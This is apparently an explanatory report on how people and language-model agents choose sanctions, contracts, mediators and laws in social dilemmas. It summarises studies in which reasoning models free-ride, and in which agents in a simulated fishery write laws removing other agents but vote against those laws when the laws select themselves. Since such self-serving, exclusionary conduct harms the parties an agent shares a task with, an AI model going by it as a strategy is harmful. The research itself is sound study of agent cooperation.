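A voter who assumes that everyone will go on cheating expects the fee to cut their payoff from 1 to −2, and votes against it. A more careful voter, who plans to become honest but expects the other side to keep cheating, expects 0 instead of 1 and also votes against it. A voter who plans to be honest will support the fee only if they believe the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of becoming honest too.

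The mistake can also make a harmful change look attractive. If both agents are honest under the fee, abolishing it doesn't lower any payoff in the table, and an agent that thinks its partner will stay honest expects to get 5 by cheating. But once the fee is gone, both agents cheat and each gets 1.

Dal Bó and colleagues found both mistakes in a laboratory experiment. Most subjects voted against policies that imposed direct costs but would have freed them from a social dilemma. Subjects also supported policies that brought direct benefits but created a social dilemma. They underestimated how much other people would change their behaviour, and this had a causal effect on how they voted. This is stronger evidence of misjudgement than the choices in Zhong and colleagues' games, where people may have had other reasons for not choosing stability.

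Experience may correct the mistake. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people at first avoided a group with sanctions but later moved to it. But a group that votes against the change doesn't get to experience its effects.

Another solution is to design the change so that people gain from it even if they are wrong about everyone else. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, had participants vote between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have made them better off. The reform took one of three forms:

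| Reform | Support |
|---|---|
| A tax on harmful behaviour | 27.5% |
| The tax with added priority incentives | 41.7% |
| Priority incentives alone | 70% |

The priority incentives made reform attractive even to voters who expected others not to adjust. Most of the difference in support came from participants with biased beliefs, as expected if the incentives worked by making those beliefs matter less.

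A comparable change to the file exchange would keep the fee and add a bonus of 2 for an honest agent whose partner cheats. A voter who expects the other side to keep cheating then expects 2 with the reform and 1 without it, so they vote for it. Once the reform is in force, both agents are honest, so nobody has to pay the bonus.

The escrow service has a similar advantage because it protects an honest agent whose partner cheats. An agent that expects the worst of its partner has nothing to gain from escrow, but no reason to vote against it.

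## Language models choosing between groups with and without sanctions

People can also choose rules without a vote, by joining a group that has them. Economists call this voting with one's feet, and a seller does it when choosing between online marketplaces. People who want a rule can form a group that has it, and everyone else can see how that group does.

### How people moved to the group with sanctions

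Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006, and *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in full. Eighty-four students played 30 rounds in populations of 12. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to put into that group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, including those who had put in nothing.

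Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanction-free group kept theirs, while members of the sanctioning group could spend theirs to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.

The common pool is a social dilemma. In a group of 12, a contributed token returns only 0.13 to the member who gave it, so a member earns more by keeping it. But each member earns 52 if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. These earnings don't depend on group size, so members of a small group who all contribute everything can earn as much each as those in a large one.

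Only 36.9% of people joined the sanctioning group in the first round. At first they earned 38.1 on average, against 44.4 in the other group. Free-riders, who contributed 5 tokens or fewer, earned 30.2 under sanctions and 49.7 without them. From the fifth round, however, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free group, and people kept switching to it. By the last round, 92.9% had joined the sanctioning group. Its members contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, and the few people left in the other group contributed nothing.

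This started with a small minority, the 13.1% of all participants who in the first round joined the sanctioning group, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish people who gave little. Self-interest doesn't explain the punishing, because a member could earn more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others. Yet 62.9% of those who switched to the sanctioning group began punishing immediately. Punishing became cheaper as fewer people needed punishing, and by the end it cost high contributors less than 2% of their earnings.

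A majority vote in the first round would have rejected sanctions by 63% to 37%. Instead, the minority could join the group with sanctions, and the rest could see the results. In a follow-up with a group that allowed only punishment, Gürerk told new participants how an earlier session had gone. They were less reluctant to join and reached full cooperation sooner.

The finding that people move to the group with sanctions has replicated better than the finding that they are reluctant to join it at first. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Between 64% and 97% of participants in each laboratory chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and five of the laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. But between 53%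 and 69% had already chosen it in the first round, so people aren't generally averse to sanctions at the start.

### Seven agents and the same two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave this choice to language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, with the same 20 tokens, multiplier of 1.6 and prices for punishment and reward. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and anonymous results for everyone in both groups. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

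If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, and six contribute everything while the seventh contributes nothing, the pool of 120 tokens grows to 192. Each agent then receives 27.4 tokens.

| | Each contributor | The free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 0 | 20 |
| Share of the pool | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Second set of tokens | 20 | 20 |
| Total before sanctions | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| Total if each contributor spends 1 token on punishment | 46.4 | 49.4 |

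The free-rider would have earned 52 by contributing, so one punishment token from each of the others is enough to leave it worse off for free-riding. But a purely selfish contributor would keep its token, since punishing gains it nothing in that round.

A selfish agent's best choice depends on whether both groups receive the second 20 tokens. If only the sanctioning group did, the tokens alone would be a good reason to join it, whatever the agent thought of the sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* mentions them only for that group in its main text, but its appendix includes a sample of the data shown to agents in which a member of the sanction-free group also gets 20 in the second stage. The published averages confirm that both groups received the tokens. Agents running on o1-mini, an OpenAI model, spent 72% of their time in the sanction-free group and earned 39.8 tokens a round. Without the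 extra tokens in that group, they could have averaged at most about 29.

With equal tokens, an agent's best choice depends on the other agents. If nobody will spend tokens to punish, free-riding is the best reply in either group, and a selfish agent gets 40 in both if everyone free-rides. If enough members punish, a selfish agent does best to join them, contribute, and leave the punishing to others, for a payoff close to 52. So an agent may join the sanctioning group out of pure selfishness, or stay out because it doubts that anyone will enforce the rules.

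Under the formula in the prompts, an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 for every token it contributes, so it can earn 52 without cooperating with anybody. One agent running on o1-preview, another OpenAI model, worked this out in round 14. The experiment with people had prevented this by paying a lone member 40.

### Which models chose sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

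| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
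| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 100.0% | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, which fits the paper's headline finding that reasoning models become free-riders. The models' choice of group doesn't follow the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini joined the sanctioning group less often than o3-mini did at its medium and high settings, and as o3-mini's reasoning increased, its rate of joining rose from 42.9% to 100% and then fell to 70.5%. "Free-rider" is also a poor description of o3-mini at medium, because its agents always contributed more than 5 tokens. In the run that the paper quotes, they all gave exactly 10 in every round.

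The sample is also small. OpenAI made all three reasoning models, and the figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort come from a single run each. The other figures are averages of five runs.

Payoffs don't follow the choice of group closely either. Every contributed token adds 0.6 to the agents' combined earnings, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and a punishment token destroys 4 in total. The average payoff should therefore be 40, plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus 4 for each punishment token per agent. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and they earned what this formula gives for their contributions. Llama's agents contributed far more but earned less, which implies about one punishment token per agent per round. At its high setting, o3-mini's agents contributed 12.6 tokens and spent roughly 2.6 on punishment. They earned 37, less than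 the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

People had similar losses at first, but theirs led to lasting cooperation. The behavior of one o1-mini agent suggests why that might not happen among copies of one model. It joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed 10 tokens, and finished the round at about −10.7 because the others punished it. It then moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing. It was still there in round 6, citing that first loss. Among people, a minority kept contributing and punishing until their group became the better one to be in. Seven copies of o1-mini may not include such a minority. Mixed groups would be a useful test, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't report any.

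### Dispositions, not selfish strategies

The prompts described the rules and asked each agent to "reason deeply about the best strategy", but set no goal and didn't say whether "best" meant best for the agent or for the group. The results therefore show the default dispositions of models available in early 2025, when the simulations ran. The same models might act differently if a company told them to maximise its profit, which is the more likely instruction for a purchasing agent.

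Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for choosing a group. Agents mentioned maximising their own payoffs in 94% of explanations, both for the models that became more cooperative and for o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. In 83% of explanations, agents from the cooperative models also said their choice would foster cooperation, compared with 29% for o1-mini. The o1-mini agents far more often mentioned avoiding risk (37% against 6%) and avoiding complexity (27% against under 1%).

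These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choices. In one round, an o1-preview agent justified contributing all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

Changing the rules is a better test of whether agents consider how well sanctions will work. In single runs with Llama, the researchers either cut the damage from a punishment token from 3 to 1 or raised its cost from 1 to 3. Llama's agents chose the sanctioning group every time in both versions. Agents that were weighing the effect of sanctions might sometimes have chosen the other group in at least one version. Llama's preference looks more like a fixed habit, perhaps learned from descriptions of experiments like the one in 2006.

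The order of the options may matter too. The prompts always listed the sanction-free group first, and the paper reports no test with the order reversed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that swapping the order of two actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. An effect that large would be enough to switch a model from avoiding sanctions to seeking them.

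### Rewards instead of punishment

The most cooperative models reached roughly the same outcome as people, but with a different mix of rewards and punishments. People used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and Llama gave about 17 rewards for each punishment.

Relying on rewards would probably have failed with people. When Gürerk offered a group that allowed only rewards, cooperation started fairly high but then declined, while a group that allowed only punishment did as well as one that allowed both. In the original experiment, people who were punished contributed more in the next round, whereas rewards had no clear effect. Rewards have to be paid every round, but the threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

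Llama's agents might have contributed just as much without sanctions. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because they almost never entered the sanction-free group, and agents from models that did enter it may have chosen it because they already planned to free-ride. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers have to assign agents to the groups instead of letting them choose.

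Other experiments with a common pool suggest that some models keep contributing where people would not. People typically give about half their tokens at first, then gradually less. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, regardless of model size. Bin Tareaf tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in groups of four. Eight of eleven models gave about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people's contributions by the end. However, o1-mini's contributions collapsed. Still, an agent that joins a sanctioning group because people need sanctions could be wrong about whether other agents need them.

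### Sanctions and equality

Sanctions can support cooperation without making a protocol fair. Both groups in these experiments are symmetric protocols, since all members have the same moves. Both can also produce equal outcomes, with each member getting 52 if everyone contributes and nobody punishes, or 40 if everyone free-rides. The choice between the groups is mostly about the total payoff.

In between, punishment can reduce inequality by narrowing a free-rider's lead, as in the example above, but rewards can increase it. One o1-preview agent earned 66 in a round where it received 19 reward tokens. Since a group can't average more than 52, at least one other member must have earned less than 52.

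Who holds the power to sanction matters more. In another of Gürerk's experiments, a team leader chose whether to motivate teammates with rewards or punishments, and nobody could punish the leader. About 90% of leaders began with rewards, but by the last phase 60% had chosen punishment. Contributions were higher under punishment, but teammates earned less than they did under rewards. Leaders earned somewhat more, though that difference could be due to chance. When a teammate had contributed more than the leader, the leader still punished them 28% of the time. A group has to offer its members a reasonable deal when everyone holds the same sanctions and can leave, but these teammates had no other group to join.

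### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the group-choice experiment with 2026 models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026), which reviews work on institutions for AI agents, still relies on the 2025 study for this point.

Related evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less, and groups with more of them earned less in total. But van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size in a simulation where agents draw on a shared resource. One possible reason is that overusing the resource destroys an agent's own future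 income, so even a selfish agent that thinks ahead has reason to hold back. In the common pool, by contrast, each round starts afresh with 20 tokens.

Newer reasoning models may also be more responsive to the agents around them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 adjusted to a partner's strategy more strongly than non-reasoning models did. Such models might join a successful sanctioning group, as people did, but might also leave a struggling one sooner.

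Groups of agents may not need punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions. Like the escrow service for supplier files, such a mediator protects an honest agent without requiring other agents to pay for enforcement.

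## Language models proposing and voting on contracts and mediators

The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* chose between two ready-made groups, and their prompts set no goal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, changed both conditions. They told each agent to maximise its own points and let the agents write the rules themselves. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, once with reasoning and once without. Every possible line-up of these six played each of four social dilemmas three times:

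- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
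- **Trust Game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If the partner keeps everything from a trusting investor, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

### How a contract or a mediator changes the game

A contract attaches a payment to each action. If the payment is positive, the agent who takes that action collects it from the other players in equal parts, and if it is negative, the agent pays that amount to them. Contracts therefore move points between players without creating any.

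The exchange of supplier files shows how this makes cooperation pay. Suppose the agents sign a contract that pays 3 for sending the real file and nothing for sending a doctored one:

| | B sends the real file | B sends a doctored file |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends the real file** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A sends a doctored file** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cheats an honest partner still earns 5 from the exchange but owes 3 of it, so it keeps 2. Each agent now earns more by being honest, whatever the other does. If both are honest, each owes the other 3 and the payments cancel. Any payment above 2 would work.

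A mediator acts for the agents that delegate to it. It follows a plan that everyone knows in advance, and its choice depends only on how many agents have delegated. A good mediator for the file exchange sends both real files if both agents delegate, and a doctored file if only one does. This protects an agent that delegates alone from exploitation. An agent whose partner has delegated gets 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 by acting alone.

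The agents settled on a contract or mediator in stages:

1. Each agent proposed one.
2. Each agent approved or rejected every proposal. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random.
3. If the winner was a contract, each agent decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if all of them signed. If it was a mediator, each agent decided for itself whether to delegate.
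4. The agents played the game under the resulting rules.

### How much the agents cooperated

Without any such device, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, but in the public goods game it kept its point instead of contributing it about 80% of the time. Non-reasoning models had cooperated much more in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Newer training and the instruction to maximise points may each explain part of the difference.

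Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table shows results for each game on this scale, including a version in which the same players met repeatedly.

| Game | No device | Repeated play | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
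| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game, but they did worse than either alternative in the Trust Game. Reputation helped least. When agents changed partners every round and could see each other's past behaviour, the average was 0.23 to 0.32, depending on how much history they saw.

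The researchers then applied replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs become more common. The averages for contracts and mediators both rose to about 1.00 and the average for repeated play to 0.99, while the average without a device fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Selection favours cooperation under a good contract because cooperating brings a higher payoff. It also removed the gap between contracts and mediators, which came largely from GPT-4o and Qwen failing to delegate consistently. But this procedure only changes the proportions of six existing models. A company could train an agent to exploit weak contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

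### How good the proposals were

One well-designed proposal is often enough, since the other agents only have to recognise it. At least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time in all conditions except mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. Once a contract won the vote, agents signed it unanimously at even higher rates.

The quality of the proposals depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where designs by GPT-4o and by either GPT-5.2 or Qwen often failed.

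A contract passes the stricter test if cooperating is at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. Contracts passed 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, Claude's contracts passed 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Claude's contracts usually made cooperation an equilibrium but did not pass the stricter test.

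Part of the difficulty may be the size of the payment each game requires. In the public goods game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by half a point, so a contract that pays 1 point more for contributing is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra payment has to exceed 1 point. Qwen's contracts in that game achieved only an equilibrium, which by the paper's definitions means they paid exactly 1 point more for cooperating and left agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

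In the Trust Game, the extra payment has to be at least 10, because the partner gets 20 by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them. The investor needs no payment to cooperate with a partner that shares, since it gets 10 by cooperating and 6 otherwise. The format allowed only one payment per action for both roles, so an agent that works out the payment from the investor's position will set it far too low for the partner.

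Extra rules can also confuse weaker agents. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included the Stag Hunt, in which players only need to coordinate on the outcome they both like best. Contracts were the only device that did not solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### What the equilibrium theorem leaves open

The experiment rests on a theorem about what rational agents could achieve. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some combination of actions to an equilibrium of the game, contracts or mediators make it possible to reach the better payoffs in equilibrium, even if the original game did not. Repeated play and reputation with full histories also make this possible if the players are likely enough to continue.

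In the proof for contracts, every agent proposes the same contract, which pays an agent that does its part a sum from each of the others larger than anything an agent could gain by doing something else. The agents approve and sign only this contract. If any other contract wins, they refuse to sign it and play the original equilibrium, so an agent gains nothing by proposing a different one.

But refusing everything is also an equilibrium. If B will reject any contract and then cheat, A gains nothing by signing and does best to cheat as well. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium agents will reach, so the experiment is the only evidence that language models reach the better one.

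The theorem does not favour equality either. Suppose the original equilibrium gives two agents 1 each, and they could instead reach either 5 each or 9 and 2. Both agents would gain from either alternative, so the theorem covers both. In the second case, the agent receiving 2 signs because refusing would leave it with 1. Some contracting rules do exclude wasteful equilibria, but Tewolde and colleagues, citing Haupt and colleagues, note that these rules can distribute the gains unequally.

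### Mutual gain and equal division

In a small example from *CoopEval*, player 1 can give up 1 point so that player 2 gains 10. Without a contract, player 1 refuses, keeping its 1 point and leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 2 contracts to give 5 points in return, each ends up with 5.

The even split comes from the choice of 5, which self-interest does not require. Any payment above 1 and below 10 leaves both players better off than before:

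| Payment | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Both self-interested players want a contract, but player 2 would like to pay just over 1 and player 1 would like to receive almost 10.

The agents in the experiment never had to settle a disagreement of this kind. In all four games, full cooperation gives every player the same number of points, even in the Trust Game, where the roles are unequal. The contracts couldn't change this, because the researchers designed them to set the same payment for an action for every player, so the payments cancelled out when everyone cooperated. Even agents that wanted only to escape mutual defection would therefore have ended up with equal shares.

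The paper reports which proposals agents approved and signed, and whether cooperation was an equilibrium under them. It does not measure how the proposed contracts would have divided the gains. A better test of fairness would let contracts set different payments for different players, in a game where many ways of dividing the gains are better for everyone than no contract.

Although full cooperation paid everyone equally, the models' average results under contracts did not come out equal:

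| Game | If all defect | If all cooperate | Highest model average | Lowest model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 2.00 (both versions of Gemini) | 1.61 (GPT-4o) |
| Public goods game | 1 | 1.5 | 1.78 (Qwen) | 0.85 (Claude) |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 5.33 (Gemini without reasoning) | 2.31 (GPT-4o) |
| Trust Game | 4 | 10 | 10.94 (Gemini without reasoning) | 6.14 (Qwen) |

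An agent can earn more than it would under full cooperation in two ways. It can defect under a contract that sets too small a penalty for defecting, or it can cooperate under a contract with large payments and collect from an agent that defects by mistake. The averages don't show how often each happened. Because one agent gains from another's mistakes in the second case, weaker models may lose to stronger ones even when the contract has the same terms for everyone.

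Claude did worse in the public goods game with contracts available than without them, when it averaged 1.04. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its result with contracts has a margin of ±0.62, so a few very unfavorable contracts could account for most of the loss. Still, the right to refuse a contract protects an agent only if it can predict what will happen after it signs.

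The researchers used GPT-5.2 as a judge to check the agents' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Under every device, the most common justifications for cooperating were maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. The agents almost never cited a wish to reduce inequality.

This fits the instruction to maximise points, but it is weak evidence about how the agents chose their rules. For contracts and mediators, the judge read only the reasoning behind the final move, after the vote. An agent that cared about how gains were divided would have had more reason to mention it when proposing or approving a contract. Agreements to cooperate in these games also left little inequality to object to.

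### Promises that need no signature

The contracts work partly because everyone must sign them. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who can make binding promises of payment without anyone else's consent. They found that self-interested players may use such promises to manipulate each other, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

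Their first example is the file exchange with 1 point subtracted from every payoff. In the original numbers, suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for a real file. Neither then gains by cheating an honest partner, and mutual honesty is an equilibrium. But A can do better by replacing its promise with an offer to pay B 1.10 for every real file that either of them sends:

| | B sends the real file | B sends a doctored file |
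|---|---|---|
| **A sends the real file** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **A sends a doctored file** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A's promise to pay when A itself is honest gives A a reason to cheat. B knows this, and its best reply is to send the real file and collect 1.10. A gets 3.9 instead of 3, B gets 1.1, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

B could do the same to A. Either agent could secure nearly 4 if it alone made promises, and no outcome gives both of them that much. Jackson and Wilkie prove that mutual honesty is therefore not an equilibrium in this game. The only equilibria are wasteful ones in which the agents choose their promises at random.

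Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as showing that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the result depends on the payoffs. If A earned 4 instead of 5 by cheating an honest partner, it would keep at most 3 after paying B to be honest, which is no better than mutual honesty. Jackson and Wilkie show that cooperation can then be an equilibrium. The same calculation shows that cooperation can also be an equilibrium with the payoffs in *CoopEval*. A defector there earns 3 but has to pay its partner just over 1 to cooperate, so it keeps slightly less than the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

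A promise can also serve as a threat. In one version of Chicken, the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves while the second goes straight. The promise makes swerving so expensive that the first driver will certainly go straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first never has to pay.

Jackson and Wilkie find that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. Having more players helps here, which is unusual among results on choosing rules. When A promises to pay B 10 if A cheats, B can cancel the promise by offering to return the 10. If A makes the same promise to both B and C, B would have to offer 20 to cancel both promises while receiving only 10. Two agents can get the same benefit by adding a third party with no stake in the game. This argument assumes that players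 act separately, since B and C together could still cancel A's promises.

Another remedy is a contract that pools the agents' payoffs and splits the total in fixed shares. With an even split, each agent in the file exchange gets 3 if both are honest, 2.5 if one cheats and 1 if both do. Both agents then want the largest total, and neither gains from further promises. Self-interested agents therefore have a reason to share, but not to share equally, because a 70 to 30 split would have the same effect. B would still prefer its 1.8 from mutual honesty to the 1 it gets without a contract.

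### Small promises with a right to stop

Consent can also work without a single contract that everyone signs. In *CoopEval*, an agent could refuse the contract and keep the original game. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) introduces a protocol that builds up commitments over several rounds. In each round, players publicly promise payments up to a small fixed limit, and these promises are binding. Another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the players play the game with the promises made so far.

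One of their examples could describe a customer and a supplier deciding whether to move to a new delivery schedule. If both move, the customer gains 10 and the supplier loses 3. If only one moves, each loses 2, and if neither moves, both get 0. Without payments, they keep the current schedule.

If the customer can make one promise of any size, it needs to offer only 1. A supplier that expects the customer to move then loses 2 whether it moves or not, so moving together becomes an equilibrium. The customer has no reason to offer more, even though an offer of 1 leaves the supplier worse off than under the old schedule.

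With a limit of 1 per round, the customer can instead add 1 to its promise in each of six rounds. This raises the supplier's payoff from the new schedule from −3 to 3 and lowers the customer's from 10 to 4, and both switch to it. If either departs from this plan, they stop and keep the old schedule, which gives each of them 0. The limit keeps this threat credible because no single promise is large enough to prevent the old schedule from being an equilibrium.

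Geffner and colleagues prove that the protocol can support any division of the largest possible total that gives every player more than the original equilibrium did. The proof requires that the limit be small enough and that the original equilibrium survive small changes in the payoffs. In the example, the total is 7, so the two companies could end up with 3.5 each or with 6.9 and 0.1. The consent rule prevents the supplier from losing by the move but allows the customer to keep nearly all of the gain.

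Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division that applies unless the players agree on another. It could split the gain equally or divide the total in proportion to what each player had at the start. If two players start with 1 and 3 and can reach a total of 8, splitting the gain equally gives them 3 and 5, and dividing the total proportionally gives them 2 and 6.

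## Language models writing laws for a shared fishery

In *CoopEval*, a contract applied to an agent only if that agent signed it. Under majority rule, three agents out of five can bind the other two, even to a law that harms them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies how language models use this power when a shared resource may not feed everyone.

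### How the agents make a law

Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds lawmaking to a simulated fishery called GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced the original in 2024, when even the best survival rate was below 54%. In the new version, five agents running on the same model fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

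S(t+1) = min[C(t+1), 2 × max(0, S(t) − H(t))]

S is the stock of fish, H is the agents' total catch and C is the lake's capacity. If the lake is full at 100, the agents can catch 50 and it will be full again in the next round. Each agent needs 7 units a round. It covers any shortfall from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

Rehm set three levels of scarcity by changing only the capacity:

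| Scarcity | Capacity | Catch the lake can sustain | Catch five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 by the end | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 by the end | 35 |

In the duress condition, catching half the capacity every round yields 420 units over the whole game, exactly what five agents need. They can all survive only if they save some of the early surplus. In the fatal scarcity condition, the lake can eventually feed only four agents.

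After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, move units between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. Software tests each program on a copy of the game, and if a program is faulty, the agent that wrote it gets up to two attempts to repair it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the changes the law would make immediately. If a majority approves, the program runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

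### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested two models from each of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B and the smaller Flash, and Mistral's Large 3 and Small 4. Each model played five games per condition, so each cell of the table below covers 40 games. A group succeeds if it completes all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents removed by law don't count as starved, so a group can succeed with only one member left. The Gini coefficients are for the agents' total catches, on a scale from 0 to 100.

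| Scarcity | Success without laws | Success with laws | Gini without laws | Gini with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% | 8.2 | 8.7 |

When fish were abundant, 30 groups succeeded with laws and 21 without. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = .211). The difference also varied by model. With laws, Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. When fish were scarce, laws did not significantly improve survival.

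The fall in inequality from 7.9 to 4.5 could be due to chance. If it is real, it was probably a side effect of protecting the stock. Catch limits were the most common kind of proposal, at 46.6%, and a limit that applies to everyone also evens out catches.

### Voting on who must leave

When the lake can feed only four of the five agents, removing one early could save the rest. A selfish agent that didn't know whom the law would remove should want such a law, because a random choice would give it a four-in-five chance of staying. In the games with laws, fewer than one agent in ten was alive at the end.

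The agents often wrote removal laws but almost never passed them. Across all three levels of scarcity, they passed 35.4% of the proposed catch limits and 23.4% of the welfare laws. They passed only 1.6% of the laws that the test run showed would remove a particular agent. Many of these laws were harsher than a well-stocked lake would require. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 removal laws would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

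Self-interest was clearest when agents voted on their own proposals. They were willing to write impersonal rules, but usually didn't support them after learning that the rules selected them for removal. In 98.3% of removal laws, the program named nobody and selected agents by a general rule, such as their position in a list. The author learned whom the rule selected only from the test run. Seven of the eight models were less likely to support their own law if it selected them than if it selected a peer. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85% of the time when the law selected a peer and 3% when it selected the author.

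The agents weren't purely selfish, though. Under fatal scarcity, they voted for only 18% of the removal laws that would have spared them. A purely selfish agent would usually support such a law, because it would remove competitors and leave the agent more fish.

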